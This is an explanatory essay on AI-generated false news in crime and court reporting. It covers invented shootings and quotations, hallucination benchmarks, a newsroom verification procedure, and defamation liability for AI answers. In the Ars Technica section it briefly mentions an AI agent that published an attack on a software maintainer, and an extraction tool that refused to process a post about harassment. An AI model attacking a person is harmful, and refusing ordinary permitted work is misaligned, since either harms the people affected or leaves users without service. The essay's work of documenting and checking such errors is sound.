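NewsBreak is an American app that publishes articles from other outlets and rewrites some local news with AI. On Christmas Eve 2023 it published an article headlined "Christmas Day Tragedy Strikes Bridgeton, New Jersey Amid Rising Gun Violence in Small Towns". According to the radio station New Jersey 101.5, the article reported that a resident of West Broad Street had died of several gunshot wounds and that the Cumberland County Prosecutor's Office was investigating. Bridgeton's police announced on 27 December that the story was "entirely false" and that nothing like it had happened there in recent memory. NewsBreak took the article down the next day.

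These dates come from a June 2024 Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2024) and by The Standard as *Top news app in US has Chinese origins and writes fiction*. If the dates are right, the article appeared the day before the death it described, so it can't have been a garbled version of a police report about a Christmas Day shooting.

Who generated the text is less clear. NewsBreak told Reuters that the false information came from a website called findplace.xyz, whose operators did not reply to questions. New Jersey 101.5 found the article credited to an outlet called New Jersey Insight. The media commentator Dan Kennedy wrote that it had originated at NewsBreak. Nobody has published the prompt or any source material. FOX 29's *AI-generated story about deadly Christmas shooting is fake, South Jersey police warn* quotes the article's first sentence, which says the town's "joyous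 celebrations" had been cut short. That could easily be a model's continuation of the headline, but the evidence doesn't rule out a fake article written by somebody else.

The story shows that a language model can produce a believable crime report from very little information. It did not have to name a victim or suspect, because the town and the prosecutor's office were real and a shooting would normally lead to an investigation. A note at the bottom said that AI tools had assisted and that the text might contain errors, but readers could not tell from it that the death was invented.

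False reports of violence can also start with people. Kennedy describes one in Newburgh, New York, which the *Mid Hudson News* published through human error. NewsBreak picked it up and added an AI-written commentary about social media's role in such violence. The model had a source this time, but the source reported an event that had not occurred, so checking the commentary against it would not have revealed the problem.

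### Charges, hearings and appeals

Hoodline's article had the wrong person but may have been right about the stage of proceedings. It described the accused as "held to answer" after a preliminary hearing, which in California means that a judge has found enough evidence to send the case to trial. The headline presented this as news of a murder charge, which normally comes before the hearing. An editor might miss this kind of mistake in a case with no confusion over names.

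One answer in the EBU's test got the order of events wrong but everything else right. Peter Sullivan, a British man, had a murder conviction quashed after more than 38 years in prison. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police had reopened the investigation after his exoneration. The EBU notes that, in the BBC article ChatGPT cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC journalist who marked the answer called it materially unfair to the force and thought it would lead to a complaint.

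A model might write this because a reopened investigation is a natural way to continue a sentence that starts with a quashed conviction, and both events had happened. A check on names and facts would miss the error because it is in the word "following".

Human writers also misreport the stage a case has reached. In his article about Bernklau, Thorne writes that the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely linked to embezzlement, "successfully sued" OpenAI in 2023. The case was undecided when the article appeared, and OpenAI won it in May 2025, according to Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*. A chatbot that found only Thorne's article could repeat the error while summarising its source accurately.

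### Words that nobody said

In July 2024 the *Cody Enterprise*, a Wyoming newspaper, reported on the sentencing of a hunter for poaching two elk. The story quoted the prosecutor saying the conviction "sends a clear message" and a game warden calling the case a reminder that poaching has serious consequences. CJ Baker, a reporter at the rival *Powell Tribune*, thought the quotes sounded like a press release. He asked the authorities for it and learned that they had never issued one. In *After getting caught fabricating quotes, Cody reporter resigns*, Baker describes how he traced these and other quotations.

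The prosecutor denied saying the words, and the warden's department said that the warden had never spoken to the *Enterprise* about the case. The reporter, who was in his first journalism job, initially told Baker that the quotes came from the charging affidavit, a sworn statement in the court file. He later acknowledged that he couldn't find them in the record either. Asked whether an AI program had made them up, he said that "could be the case". He resigned soon afterwards.

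The reporter didn't say which program he had used or what he had asked it. In *Reporter caught using artificial intelligence to create fake stories and quotes* (Hanson, 2024), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, describes one possibility, in which a user gives a chatbot a criminal affidavit and asks for an article with quotes from local officials. An affidavit written before a case reaches court can't contain a prosecutor's reaction to the sentence. If the user asks for one and supplies no other source, the model can only decline or invent it.

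An invented quotation from a prosecutor will often be convincing because prosecutors' comments after a conviction are so alike. Another *Enterprise* story quoted a shop owner on the discovery of an alleged embezzlement of more than $190,000. The owner told Baker that he could very well have said those words, but hadn't. Even a plausible quotation can do harm here, because this one had the alleged victim describing a betrayal, as though the theft were established, when the former manager had been charged but not convicted.

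Some of the bad quotes were real words attributed to the wrong person. The governor of Wyoming, for example, appeared to praise the new head of the state's game and fish department in words that the outgoing head had used in 2019. This kind of error is harder to catch than an invented quote, because an editor who searches for the words will find them.

*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that similar errors continued in 2026. *The New York Times* took more than two weeks to correct a quotation attributed to the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre that was really an AI-generated summary of his views. At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, a journalist used an AI tool to summarise expert quotes from an earlier article, but the article was missing from the input and the tool made up the results. The *Berlingske* case is especially useful to testers because the missing source explains the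 invention. They can reproduce the error by asking a model to summarise a witness's evidence without supplying that evidence.

### What the law forbids

Models can misstate the law even when they name everyone in a story correctly. In the EBU's test, Gemini's answer to the BBC was that a change in the law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the change banned their sale and supply. Perplexity's answer to Czech Radio was that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law neither prohibits nor expressly permits it.

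Both answers replace an awkward legal position with a simpler one. Bans on selling something often come with restrictions on buyers, and people may assume that an unregulated practice is forbidden. The EBU's study does not establish why the assistants gave these answers. In a report of a vape prosecution, the first error could imply that the customers had committed an offence. The second would suggest that a couple who used a surrogate had broken the law.

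Court reports contain many distinctions of this kind, often expressed in similar words. For example, buying and selling appear in the same articles. Keyword matching would probably mark Gemini's answer as correct, so the marker has to check who would be committing the offence.

HalluHard, a benchmark published in 2026, tests legal knowledge more systematically. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany wrote 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model, playing the user, asked two follow-up questions after each. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, hallucinating in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. GPT-5.2 Thinking with search hallucinated in 38.2% of cases.

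These rates average all four subjects, so they are not rates for legal questions, and the questions were deliberately hard. Both models now have successors. A more lasting result concerns the two ways in which a cited claim can fail: the source may not exist, or it may exist without supporting the claim. The published breakdown is for the research questions:

| Model | Source does not exist or is wrong | Source does not support the claim |
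|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking, with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

With search, the models seldom cited the wrong source but still often misreported its contents. If legal questions follow the same pattern, confirming that a cited judgment exists will catch only a small share of the errors. To catch the rest, someone would have to read the judgment, as the BBC's journalist read the article on Peter Sullivan.

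Hallucination rates also rose as the conversations went on, except in programming. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first answer reappeared later. A reporter who asks a chatbot about a defendant and then asks for a timeline, a profile and a headline may therefore get the same wrong charge in all of them, so their agreement would not be evidence that the charge is right.

### Why incidents cannot give a rate

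No published study appears to measure how often current models invent details when they write crime stories. HalluHard asks questions, and the incidents above are a selection of failures. Counting more incidents would not solve this, because the number that become known depends on three things:

known incidents = stories published × share with a serious error × share of those errors that become public

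The number of false accusations that become public does not show how often language models make them. Ten known cases in a year could come from 100,000 stories if 1% contained a false accusation and 1% of those became public. They could also come from a million stories with an error rate of 0.1% and the same 1% becoming public, or from 100,000 stories with an error rate of 10% if only one error in a thousand became public. Outsiders usually don't know how many stories a company's systems write, and nobody knows what share of the errors stays hidden.

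Published totals can also mix different problems. Reuters counted at least 40 instances since 2021 in which NewsBreak's use of AI tools had affected the communities it serves. Besides false stories, the total includes ten stories under invented bylines and material taken from competitors. Reuters found the instances in court documents, legal letters and a company memo, so the total covers cases that somebody had objected to. Some of the errors had nothing to do with crime. A food bank in Colorado had to turn people away on three occasions because NewsBreak had given the wrong times. NewsBreak attributed the errors to incorrect information on charities' web pages.

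A count is more informative when someone checks a complete set of texts. According to the figures in Tobitt's list, the Dutch journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations that he could not verify in 15 of 53 blog posts (28%) by Peter Vandermeersch, a former newspaper executive. Vandermeersch admitted that he had relied on AI summaries of reports. This rate reflects one man's way of working, and he was writing about journalism. The *Cody Enterprise* had found seven stories with AI-generated quotes when Hanson's report appeared, but nobody can calculate a rate without the number of stories checked.

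Incidents can suggest what to test. After the Sydney and Tübingen cases, a tester might take 100 court reports, leave in the bylines and picture credits, and ask a model to name the accused. A second run could label each credited name as "reporter" or "illustrator". If the wrong accusations disappeared, the newsroom would have a simple fix. A third run could join the name of a police force or prosecutor to the first word of each report, as in the Hoodline case. A few wrong accusations in 100 reports would show that the tool needs a safeguard, even if the exact rate remained uncertain.

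### Local cases, recent cases and little-known people

HalluHard includes a controlled experiment that helps to explain why minor cases are so risky. The researchers asked 350 short questions, some about invented subjects and others about real but obscure ones, such as rarely cited papers and works in local galleries. Models were far more likely to hallucinate about the obscure subjects than the invented ones, where they tended to abstain. The researchers think a model's training data contains enough fragments about an obscure subject to trigger an answer, but too few to make it correct.

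A defendant in a local court may be in this position, with one or two old reports online. So may people who are well known only in connection with other people's crimes. Bernklau's name appeared on many articles, but few described him. The disappearance of Cheryl Grimmer is famous in Australia, but this did not protect the illustrator. Extensive coverage gives a model plenty of information about the main figures, while the people around the case may each appear only once. Heise online points out that lawyers and judges could face the same problem as Bernklau.

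Search does not necessarily prevent these errors. If a private person shares a name with a notorious criminal, most of the search results will be about the criminal, as Battle's complaint against Microsoft describes. The search may also find nothing about the latest hearing. Suppose the weekly paper covers Daniel Marsh's first appearance at Northfield Crown Court but has no reporter free for his trial in September. If someone asks a chatbot about the verdict in October, no news site will have published it. A careful model would answer that Marsh denied the charge and was due to stand trial. If the model invents a conviction instead, the search will find no report that contradicts it.

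Very recent crimes pose a different problem, because false reports may appear before accurate ones. In December 2025, an attack at Bondi, in Sydney, killed 15 people, and a bystander named Ahmed al-Ahmed tackled one of the alleged gunmen. Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) reports that within hours a fake news site had given the bystander a different identity, which AI helped to spread. In the EBU's test, the Finnish broadcaster Yle found that assistants often combined articles from different dates into a single misleading account. Assistants could make the same mistake with court cases that run for months.

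Errors in local stories are also less likely to be noticed. A resident of San Mateo County spotted Hoodline's mistake, and a rival newspaper investigated the quotes in Cody. NewsBreak has grown in places where the local paper has closed, so there may be no rival to check its stories. The person named may not know about the error either. Bernklau found out only because an advertisement for Copilot prompted him to enter his own name.

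## Checking model-written news before it is published

Readers, rival reporters and the people misquoted often find a model's errors only after publication. A newsroom can catch many of them earlier, mostly by ordinary reporting methods. This procedure is for a reporter who uses a model to draft or shorten a story:

1. Never ask for text that goes beyond the material supplied.
2. Give the model the documents themselves.
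3. Have it point to a passage for every claim.
4. Match each quotation to the source, character by character.
5. Check names, roles, charges and the stage of proceedings against the court record.
6. Have someone who did not write the draft sign it off.
7. Keep a log of errors.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole procedure in a newsroom. The argument for it is based on the kinds of error that models make and on three failures in 2026 in which experienced journalists published quotes that nobody had said.

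### Keeping the model to its sources

A model that has the reporter's notes on the Northfield case ("Daniel Marsh, not guilty, bail, trial 9 September") doesn't need to guess the plea, provided the request stays within the notes, as "Write two sentences from these notes" does. A request such as "Write 300 words with a comment from the police" goes beyond them, because they contain no comment and far too few facts for 300 words. A request like that may have produced the fake quotes in the *Cody Enterprise*.

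Pasting in a document is safer than giving the model a link, because a model that can't open a page may answer anyway. But a pasted document can also be cut off or go missing, as happened to the article at *Berlingske*. One quick test is to ask the model for the document's first and last sentences and compare them with the original.

A model's summary cannot replace the original document. In *I am admitting my mistake*, the former newspaper executive Peter Vandermeersch explained that he had used ChatGPT, Perplexity and a Google tool to summarise reports. He then wrote from the summaries, trusting them to be accurate, without going back to the original reports. *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that the Dutch newspaper NRC, which he once edited, found dozens of false quotations in his blog, and that seven of the people quoted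 confirmed they had never made the statements.

Vandermeersch thinks he should have presented the words as paraphrases. In *Did I Really Say That?* (*Columbia Journalism Review*, 2026), one of the people he misquoted rejects this because there were no original words to paraphrase. An invented statement gives a false account of someone's views even without quotation marks, so a paraphrase needs a source passage as much as a quotation does.

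To make this practical, the reporter can tell the model to copy out, next to each claim, the words it relied on. For a fuller version of the Northfield story, the result might look like this:

| Claim in the draft | Passage the model gives | What the reporter finds |
|---|---|---|
| Daniel Marsh denied burglary | "Daniel Marsh, not guilty" | The notes support it |
| He broke a window at the pharmacy | "The prosecutor said Marsh broke a window" | An allegation has become a fact |
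| Police arrested him nearby | None | The claim has to go, unless the police confirm it |

Software can confirm that each cited passage appears in the source document. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim, because models often cite a real source for something it doesn't contain.

### Matching quotations character by character

Software can do most of this check too. It first removes differences that don't matter, such as line breaks and curly versus straight quotation marks, and then searches the source for the exact words between the quotation marks. If a quotation contains an ellipsis, it searches for each part separately. Anything without a match goes back to the reporter. The search takes seconds, and an editor can run it without knowing whether the reporter used a model.

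On 13 February, the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer software maintainer who had blogged about an AI agent that attacked him online. Nobody had checked the article's quotations against his blog, and some were sentences the blog did not contain. One of them, quoted in 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, was a prediction that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". Ars withdrew the article the same day and later dismissed Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, as Futurism confirmed.

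Shambaugh and Edwards gave different accounts of where the quotes came from. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot couldn't read the page, because his blog blocks AI programs, and made the quotes up. In a statement reproduced in Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI*, Edwards wrote that he had tried an AI tool meant to extract passages word for word, but it refused to process the post, which described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's own words.

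Edwards's account is first-hand, while Shambaugh offered his only as a guess. If Edwards is right, the model had the whole post in its input, so supplying the document was not enough to prevent the error. In either case, searching the blog for each quoted sentence would have revealed the error. Aftermath points out that the post was only a couple of pages long, so checking the quotes by eye would also have been quick.

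The *New York Times* made a similar mistake in April. It quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservatives, as saying of members of parliament who had changed parties, "If these turncoats have any shred of integrity left, they should resign". According to *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*, the paper's Canada bureau chief wrote the article, which appeared on 14 April and also ran in print. The paper corrected it 17 days later. It explained in an editors' note (reproduced in Willison, 2026) that an AI tool had presented a summary of Poilievre's views as a quotation, and that the reporter should have checked it.

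In the false quotation, Poilievre demanded that the members resign that night and stand for election again the next day. In the speech that the corrected article quotes, he instead proposed that constituents "should be able to petition to throw them out", Tobitt reports. The false quotation was attributed to a speech in March. If the reporter had searched a transcript of that speech for the sentence, they would not have found it.

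Finding the words in the source document proves only that they appear there. The reporter still has to check who said them and whether the surrounding text changes their meaning. For an interview, the reporter has to check the words against the recording, because a machine transcript may contain errors.

The search also has to come after any automatic editing, which can change quotations that matched their sources in an earlier draft. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) reports that 26 quotes in his book about AI and truth turned out to be unreliable. He had used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine his language, and he writes that it "fixed" some quotes during editing.

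### Checking against the court

A crime story can name the wrong person as the accused even when every quote is correct. The reporter should list each person in the draft and confirm the main details with the court. In England and Wales, court staff must give journalists most of these details on request. Other news reports are a poor substitute, because they may be out of date or copied from one another.

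| Detail to confirm | Error it can catch |
|---|---|
| Full name, age and address | The model has merged two people with the same name |
| Role in the case | A prosecutor, reporter or illustrator has become the accused |
| Exact charge | Burglary has become robbery |
| Plea, verdict or sentence, with its date | A defendant awaiting trial has become a convicted criminal |
| Order of events | An investigation that began before an appeal ruling appears to follow it |
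| Reporting restrictions | The draft has a name that the newspaper may not print |

One call would be enough to check every item on the list for the Northfield case. The reporter should ask when the court last updated the record and write down the answer, because a plea can change between the first draft and publication.

Newsroom policies seldom go into this much detail. In CJR's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026), editors from Bloomberg, Reuters, Axios and other organisations discuss oversight, training and disclosure, but none describes a check against court records.

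### A second person, with the sources open

Writers are badly placed to catch errors in their own drafts. Edwards was working from bed with a fever and rushing to finish. He wrote that his co-author, Kyle Orland, had no part in the mistake but had trusted him to provide accurate quotes. Although the article had two bylines, nobody had compared its quotations with the blog.

A second reader who sees only the draft may not help much either. Rosenbaum's book went through five rounds of editing and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He recalls that obvious errors, such as dead links, were easy to catch, but some that "read cleanly" survived. He is defending his own book, and this is only one case, but his explanation is plausible because an editor looking for awkward prose will not stop at a smooth invented sentence. The second reader therefore needs the source documents and should sign off on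 specific checks, such as the quotations and the defendant's plea, rather than on having read the story.

People also skip checks that the rules require. In May 2025 the Danish newspaper *Politiken* published a fact box that got an author's prizes and books wrong. Tobitt reports that the paper's procedures required a person to approve every such box, but nobody had checked this one. A publishing system could hold a story back until a second person has signed off on each check. This would keep people from forgetting a check, although they could still sign without looking.

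A reporter's byline is not evidence that the reporter checked the story. In September 2026, the American site Cleveland.com published a story under the name of a reporter who was on her honeymoon and had neither written nor reviewed it.

### What to put in the log

For each error, the newsroom should log the claim, the type and severity of the error, the tool and instruction used, which check caught it, and whether it was caught before or after publication. The newsroom also needs to record how many stories it checked so that it can calculate an error rate.

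A shared log makes it harder to keep quiet about a mistake. Vandermeersch realised months before NRC contacted him that some of his quotations were wrong, and he did not correct them at the time. If he had had to record them in a log that an editor read, the editor might have suspected the rest of his posts sooner.

The log can also help to estimate how many errors everyone missed. On a sample of stories, the reporter and the editor each mark errors without seeing the other's marks. A formula that biologists use to estimate animal populations then gives

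total errors ≈ (errors found by the reporter × errors found by the editor) / errors found by both

If the reporter finds 12 errors, the editor finds 10, and 8 of these are the same, the estimated total is 15 (12 × 10 ÷ 8). Together they have found 14 different errors, so they have missed about one. If only 4 are the same, the estimate rises to 30, of which they have found 18. The formula assumes that every error is equally easy to find and that the two people work independently. Some invented details are hard for almost anyone to spot, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

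### How small error rates add up

If each claim has a chance p of being wrong, independently of the others, and a story has n claims, then

share of stories with an error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of claims are wrong and each story makes 20 claims, about 18% of stories will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁰) if errors are independent. Errors tend to cluster, which lowers this share. The average is still 0.2 errors per story, but if each faulty story contains three, as the faulty answers about the TikTok case did on average, only about 7% of stories are faulty.

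Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under a single byline on the business site Quartz on 8 October 2026, and estimated that the writer produced around 20,000 words a day. Nobody has published an error rate for those articles. But a newsroom that produced 52 stories a day, with 20 claims in each and 1% of claims wrong, would publish about ten errors daily. These errors would appear in nine or ten stories if they were independent, and in three or four if they clustered as in the TikTok answers.

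Suppose a check catches 80% of the errors. The error rate per claim falls to 0.2%, and the share of faulty stories falls from 18% to about 4%, assuming errors are independent. That still leaves two faulty stories a day. A second check that catches 80% of the errors the first one missed would reduce this to about one every two or three days.

One person cannot check stories at that pace. The 52 stories contain 1,040 claims, and checking them at 30 seconds each would take nearly nine hours, not including any time spent writing.

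### Does the checking cost more time than the model saves?

The answer depends on the story. A simple way to estimate it is

time saved = time to write by hand − (time to get a draft + number of claims × time to check each)

Suppose a story with 20 claims takes a reporter 45 minutes to write without a model and 5 minutes to draft with one. The model saves 20 minutes if each claim in its draft takes one minute to check, but no time if each takes two. This comparison somewhat understates the savings because it leaves out the time the reporter would spend checking facts when writing without a model.

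A model is hardly worth using for the two missing sentences of the Northfield report. A reporter who has the notes can type "Daniel Marsh pleaded not guilty" faster than anyone can check a machine's version. A model is more likely to save time on long documents, where reporters spend most of their time looking for the relevant passage.

These numbers are only illustrations, because newsrooms do not seem to have published measurements of both the drafting time they save and the checking time they add. In a trial that came to light in January 2023, the technology site CNET had to check its AI-drafted articles twice. Its editors wrote outlines for 77 short explainers on personal finance, had an AI tool draft them, and edited the drafts before publishing. After somebody noticed errors in one, CNET audited all 77 and corrected 41, or 53%, Tobitt reports. The tool is long out of date and only a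 small number of the explainers needed substantial correction, but the errors had all got past editors.

Automatic fact-checking could reduce the cost of checking. The news company Axios has been testing whether a tool that tidies its reporters' copy can also check facts. Its head of standards told the Columbia Journalism Review that the tool still misses errors and sometimes flags correct statements, but is getting much closer to doing this well. For now, it is useful as an extra check but not as a replacement for a second human checker.

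### Narrower uses, and the critics

Newsrooms report gains mainly from narrower tasks. When Associated Press (AP) reporters wanted to know what the American official Kash Patel had said on more than 100 podcasts, a colleague built a tool to search them. It worked so well that AP credited the colleague at the end of the story, according to *How the Associated Press Built its AI Strategy Without Breaking Trust*. AP also has an experimental assistant that translates stories and drafts headlines and summaries. Zetland, a Danish news company, built its own transcription service in 2022 and still uses it, although it has since sold the transcription business.

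These tasks are safer because the output is easy to compare with its source. A reporter can check a remark in a transcript against the recording, and an editor can check a headline against the finished story. Nieman Lab similarly considers models too unreliable to write news copy for readers but extremely useful for analysing documents or brainstorming, where a journalist can evaluate the result. Journalists still need to correct errors, such as a suggested headline that changes "charged with burglary" to "burglar".

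Evidence for the gains is mostly anecdotal. The Washington Times' *AI Policy* promises readers faster reporting and more comprehensive coverage but gives no figures. A former head of AI at the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* told CJR that its chatbot had answered seven or eight million questions without a single email about it. He took this to mean people were content to use it. The lack of emails isn't evidence of accuracy, because readers who don't notice an error have no reason to write in.

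Critics doubt that newsrooms will do the checking. According to CJR, the Irish columnist Fintan O'Toole argued after the Vandermeersch case that there is no effective "responsible use of AI" in this type of journalism, and that publishers interested in it are really looking for ways to cut jobs. If so, they are likely to drop any checking procedure that needs a second person.

People may also stop checking text that reads well. Vandermeersch had often warned colleagues about this and still fell for what he called "irresistible quotes". Some published stories have contained a chatbot's remarks to the writer. In May 2026, a *Telegraph* article about Donald Trump and Xi Jinping included, about halfway down, an offer of two more subheadings. Apparently nobody had read that paragraph closely before publication. But editors miss errors in human copy too, and these cases don't show whether they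 miss more when a machine wrote the draft. Finding out would take an experiment in which editors check matched drafts with the same errors planted in them.

The critics' point is still a good reason to prefer checks that don't depend on suspicion, such as a text search, which works the same way whether a quotation is dull or irresistible.

### What current policies allow

Most newsrooms with an AI policy forbid using generative AI to write stories, according to CJR. The details differ, as these examples from CJR, Tobitt and MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) show:

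| Organisation | Main rule on text | Review or oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Times | No AI-written article text, except in approved exceptional circumstances | Exceptions need approval |
| Bloomberg News | No using AI to write or edit a story from scratch | A person oversees everything published |
| Associated Press | Allows transcription, translation, summaries and headlines, among other uses | A journalist reviews all output |
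| Axios | No AI-written text, but allows suggestions such as headlines | Reporters edit the suggestions |
| Wall Street Journal | Allows summaries and some translation | A journalist reviews work with AI input before publication |

Other organisations have looser rules. Under Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which newsrooms can adapt, journalists "strive to verify" AI output, but a chatbot may answer readers without prior review if it has safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. The Philadelphia Inquirer promises to tell readers when AI plays a significant part in a story. This disclosure is fair to readers, but it does not correct errors such as a misreported plea.

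Most of these rules establish who is responsible but don't specify which texts that person must compare. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* has a more useful principle, which is to treat AI output as unvetted source material. A reporter who followed it would handle a model's summary like an anonymous tip and look for the document behind it.

Having a policy did not prevent any of the three failures. The chief executive of Mediahuis, the publishing group where Vandermeersch was a fellow, told The Journal that it had strict rules on diligence and human oversight. Ars Technica already banned unlabelled AI-generated material, and after its error it also barred reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they then attribute to a named source, including paraphrases. The new rule would prohibit what Edwards did, but it also prohibits using AI to find quotes in a long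 document and then checking them, which is legitimate. A newsroom that can enforce the quotation search has less need for such a broad ban.

In May the *New York Times* reminded its freelancers that it bans them from submitting anything a generative AI tool has produced, modified or enhanced, according to the memo published by Pugliese in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers*. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that staff journalists have separate guidelines and approved tools. The bureau chief who misquoted Poilievre was on the staff, so the freelancers' ban did not apply to her.

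## Who is liable for a false report

If a newspaper falsely calls someone a convicted burglar, that person can sue the paper, whether a reporter or a language model wrote the sentence. If the sentence appears in a chatbot's answer or a search summary, the obvious defendant is the company that runs the system. Courts have only begun to rule on such claims, and the first rulings have differed.

### What a claimant has to show

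A defamatory statement damages a person's reputation in the eyes of others. The legal requirements for a defamation claim vary from place to place. In *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) explains that in Delaware the statement must be defamatory, reach somebody other than the claimant, refer to the claimant and cause injury, and that the recipient must be able to understand why it is damaging.

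American claimants also have to prove fault. A private person usually needs to show only negligence, meaning a lack of reasonable care. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

English law is harder on publishers. The claimant must show serious harm to reputation, but the publisher normally has to prove that the statement is true, and an honest mistake is not in itself a defence. In 1910 the House of Lords upheld damages of £1,750 for a barrister named Artemus Jones. A newspaper had printed a comic sketch about a misbehaving churchwarden of that name, and said it had made the name up.

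A language model can easily do the same. If a newspaper printed the made-up continuation about Daniel Reeves, and a man of that name and age lived in Mill Lane, his neighbours would think he had admitted the burglary, even though the model generated the text without reference to any real person.

### The protection for court reports

Repeating someone else's accusation usually carries the same liability as making it. Without an exception to this rule, nobody could safely report on a trial, because a prosecutor's opening speech is mostly accusations that may turn out to be wrong.

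Many legal systems protect fair and accurate reports of court proceedings. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 1996 fully protects such a report of a public hearing if a newspaper publishes it around the time of the hearing. Later reports have weaker protection, which is lost if the newspaper acted with malice. Most American states similarly protect accurate reports and fair summaries of official proceedings.

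The protection depends on what happened in court, and doesn't require the accusation itself to be true. For a fuller version of the Northfield report, it would probably work like this:

| Sentence in the newspaper | What happened in court | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| "The prosecutor said Marsh broke a window" | The prosecutor said so | Protected, even if Marsh never touched the window |
| "Marsh broke a window" | The prosecutor alleged it and Marsh denied it | At risk, because an allegation has become a fact |
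| "Marsh admitted the burglary" | He pleaded not guilty | Outside the protection |
| "The judge called Marsh a menace" | The judge said nothing of the kind | Outside the protection |
| "The trial starts on 19 September" | The judge set 9 September | A small error, unlikely to matter |

If a model invents a verdict or a quotation, the report loses the defence that court reporters rely on most. Dropping an attribution is also more dangerous in court reports than in other news, because a sentence may be safe to print only with the words "the prosecutor said".

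Misreporting a plea can also prejudice a trial. If a paper reports in August that Marsh has confessed, jurors may remember it at the trial in September. English law treats a publication that creates a substantial risk of serious prejudice to active proceedings as contempt of court, even if the publisher did not intend it. Fair and accurate court reports published in good faith are protected from that rule too, but a report of an invented confession would not qualify.

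### Whose statement is it?

A search engine that links to a defamatory page is generally in a better legal position than the page's author. Google argued in Munich that its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, should be treated the same way.

The case began with a search for a Munich publisher's online shop and the word "Betrugsmasche" ("scam"), which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), the overview on 20 January opened with "Yes" and said the business was known for dubious practices. It described subscription traps, demands for bills that customers had already paid and frequent name changes, then advised readers what to do. The law firm's warning it cited was about another company and did not mention the publisher.

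The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google by email on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they then used. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text.

Google told the court that it was just displaying other people's information automatically, so it should have to act only after somebody reported an obvious violation. It argued that this one was not obvious, because it couldn't know whether the publisher had links to the other company. It also pointed to customer reviews complaining about undelivered subscriptions and poor service.

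On 28 May 2026 the court rejected most of these arguments and granted an injunction (case 26 O 869/26). It treated the overview as Google's own statement because the system had evaluated the search results, arranged them under new headings and written an answer in its own words. Above all, the overview contained accusations that none of the linked pages made, so the publisher would have had nobody to sue if Google were not responsible for them.

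Germany's highest civil court gave search engines lighter duties in 2018, partly because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The Munich judges found that this reasoning did not apply to AI Overviews, since people can still find pages through ordinary links. They also thought Google could compare an overview with its sources without contacting the websites' owners.

The reviews didn't help Google much either. They described bad service, but none described customers being tricked into subscriptions, and Munich Regional Court I did not accept anonymous reviews as proof. Google had to prove the most damaging factual claims. However, the court refused to ban a claim that the publisher worked with a particular debt collection agency. It considered this claim less damaging, so the publisher had to prove it false and hadn't.

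By the time of the hearing, searches produced a different overview, which warned readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. An injunction was still needed because the system might generate the old accusations again. Google now faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. The court awarded no damages because the publishers had asked only for an order to stop.

Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as out of the ordinary. Google said on 12 June that the case concerned "specific and narrow errors" and that it would appeal the ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). No decision on an appeal appears to have been published as of December 2026.

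A Berlin court ruled in Google's favour on 1 June in a case about overviews that recommended cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The Decoder's *Google appeals ruling that made it directly liable* presents this as the opposite conclusion and expects Google to rely on it. But the Berlin case concerned trade marks, and the two rulings may be compatible. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), a law firm's comparison, notes that the perfume overviews largely kept to the content of the search results and linked each statement to a result.

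If that distinction holds, Google's legal risk would be greatest when an overview adds something its sources lack, as happens with about one claim in nine in the test of trending searches. Google would have a better argument when an overview accurately summarises a newspaper's mistake, though the Munich judges also objected to how the system evaluated and arranged its material. The ruling came from a regional court on an application for quick relief, and a higher court could draw the distinction differently.

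### The American immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided. It is the main reason people in the United States rarely win cases against platforms over users' posts.

The immunity covers only information from "another" content provider, and the Act defines a content provider to include anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. When a chatbot invents a conviction, the company cannot point to another author. In the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh and a colleague discuss why the immunity does not protect AI-generated content.

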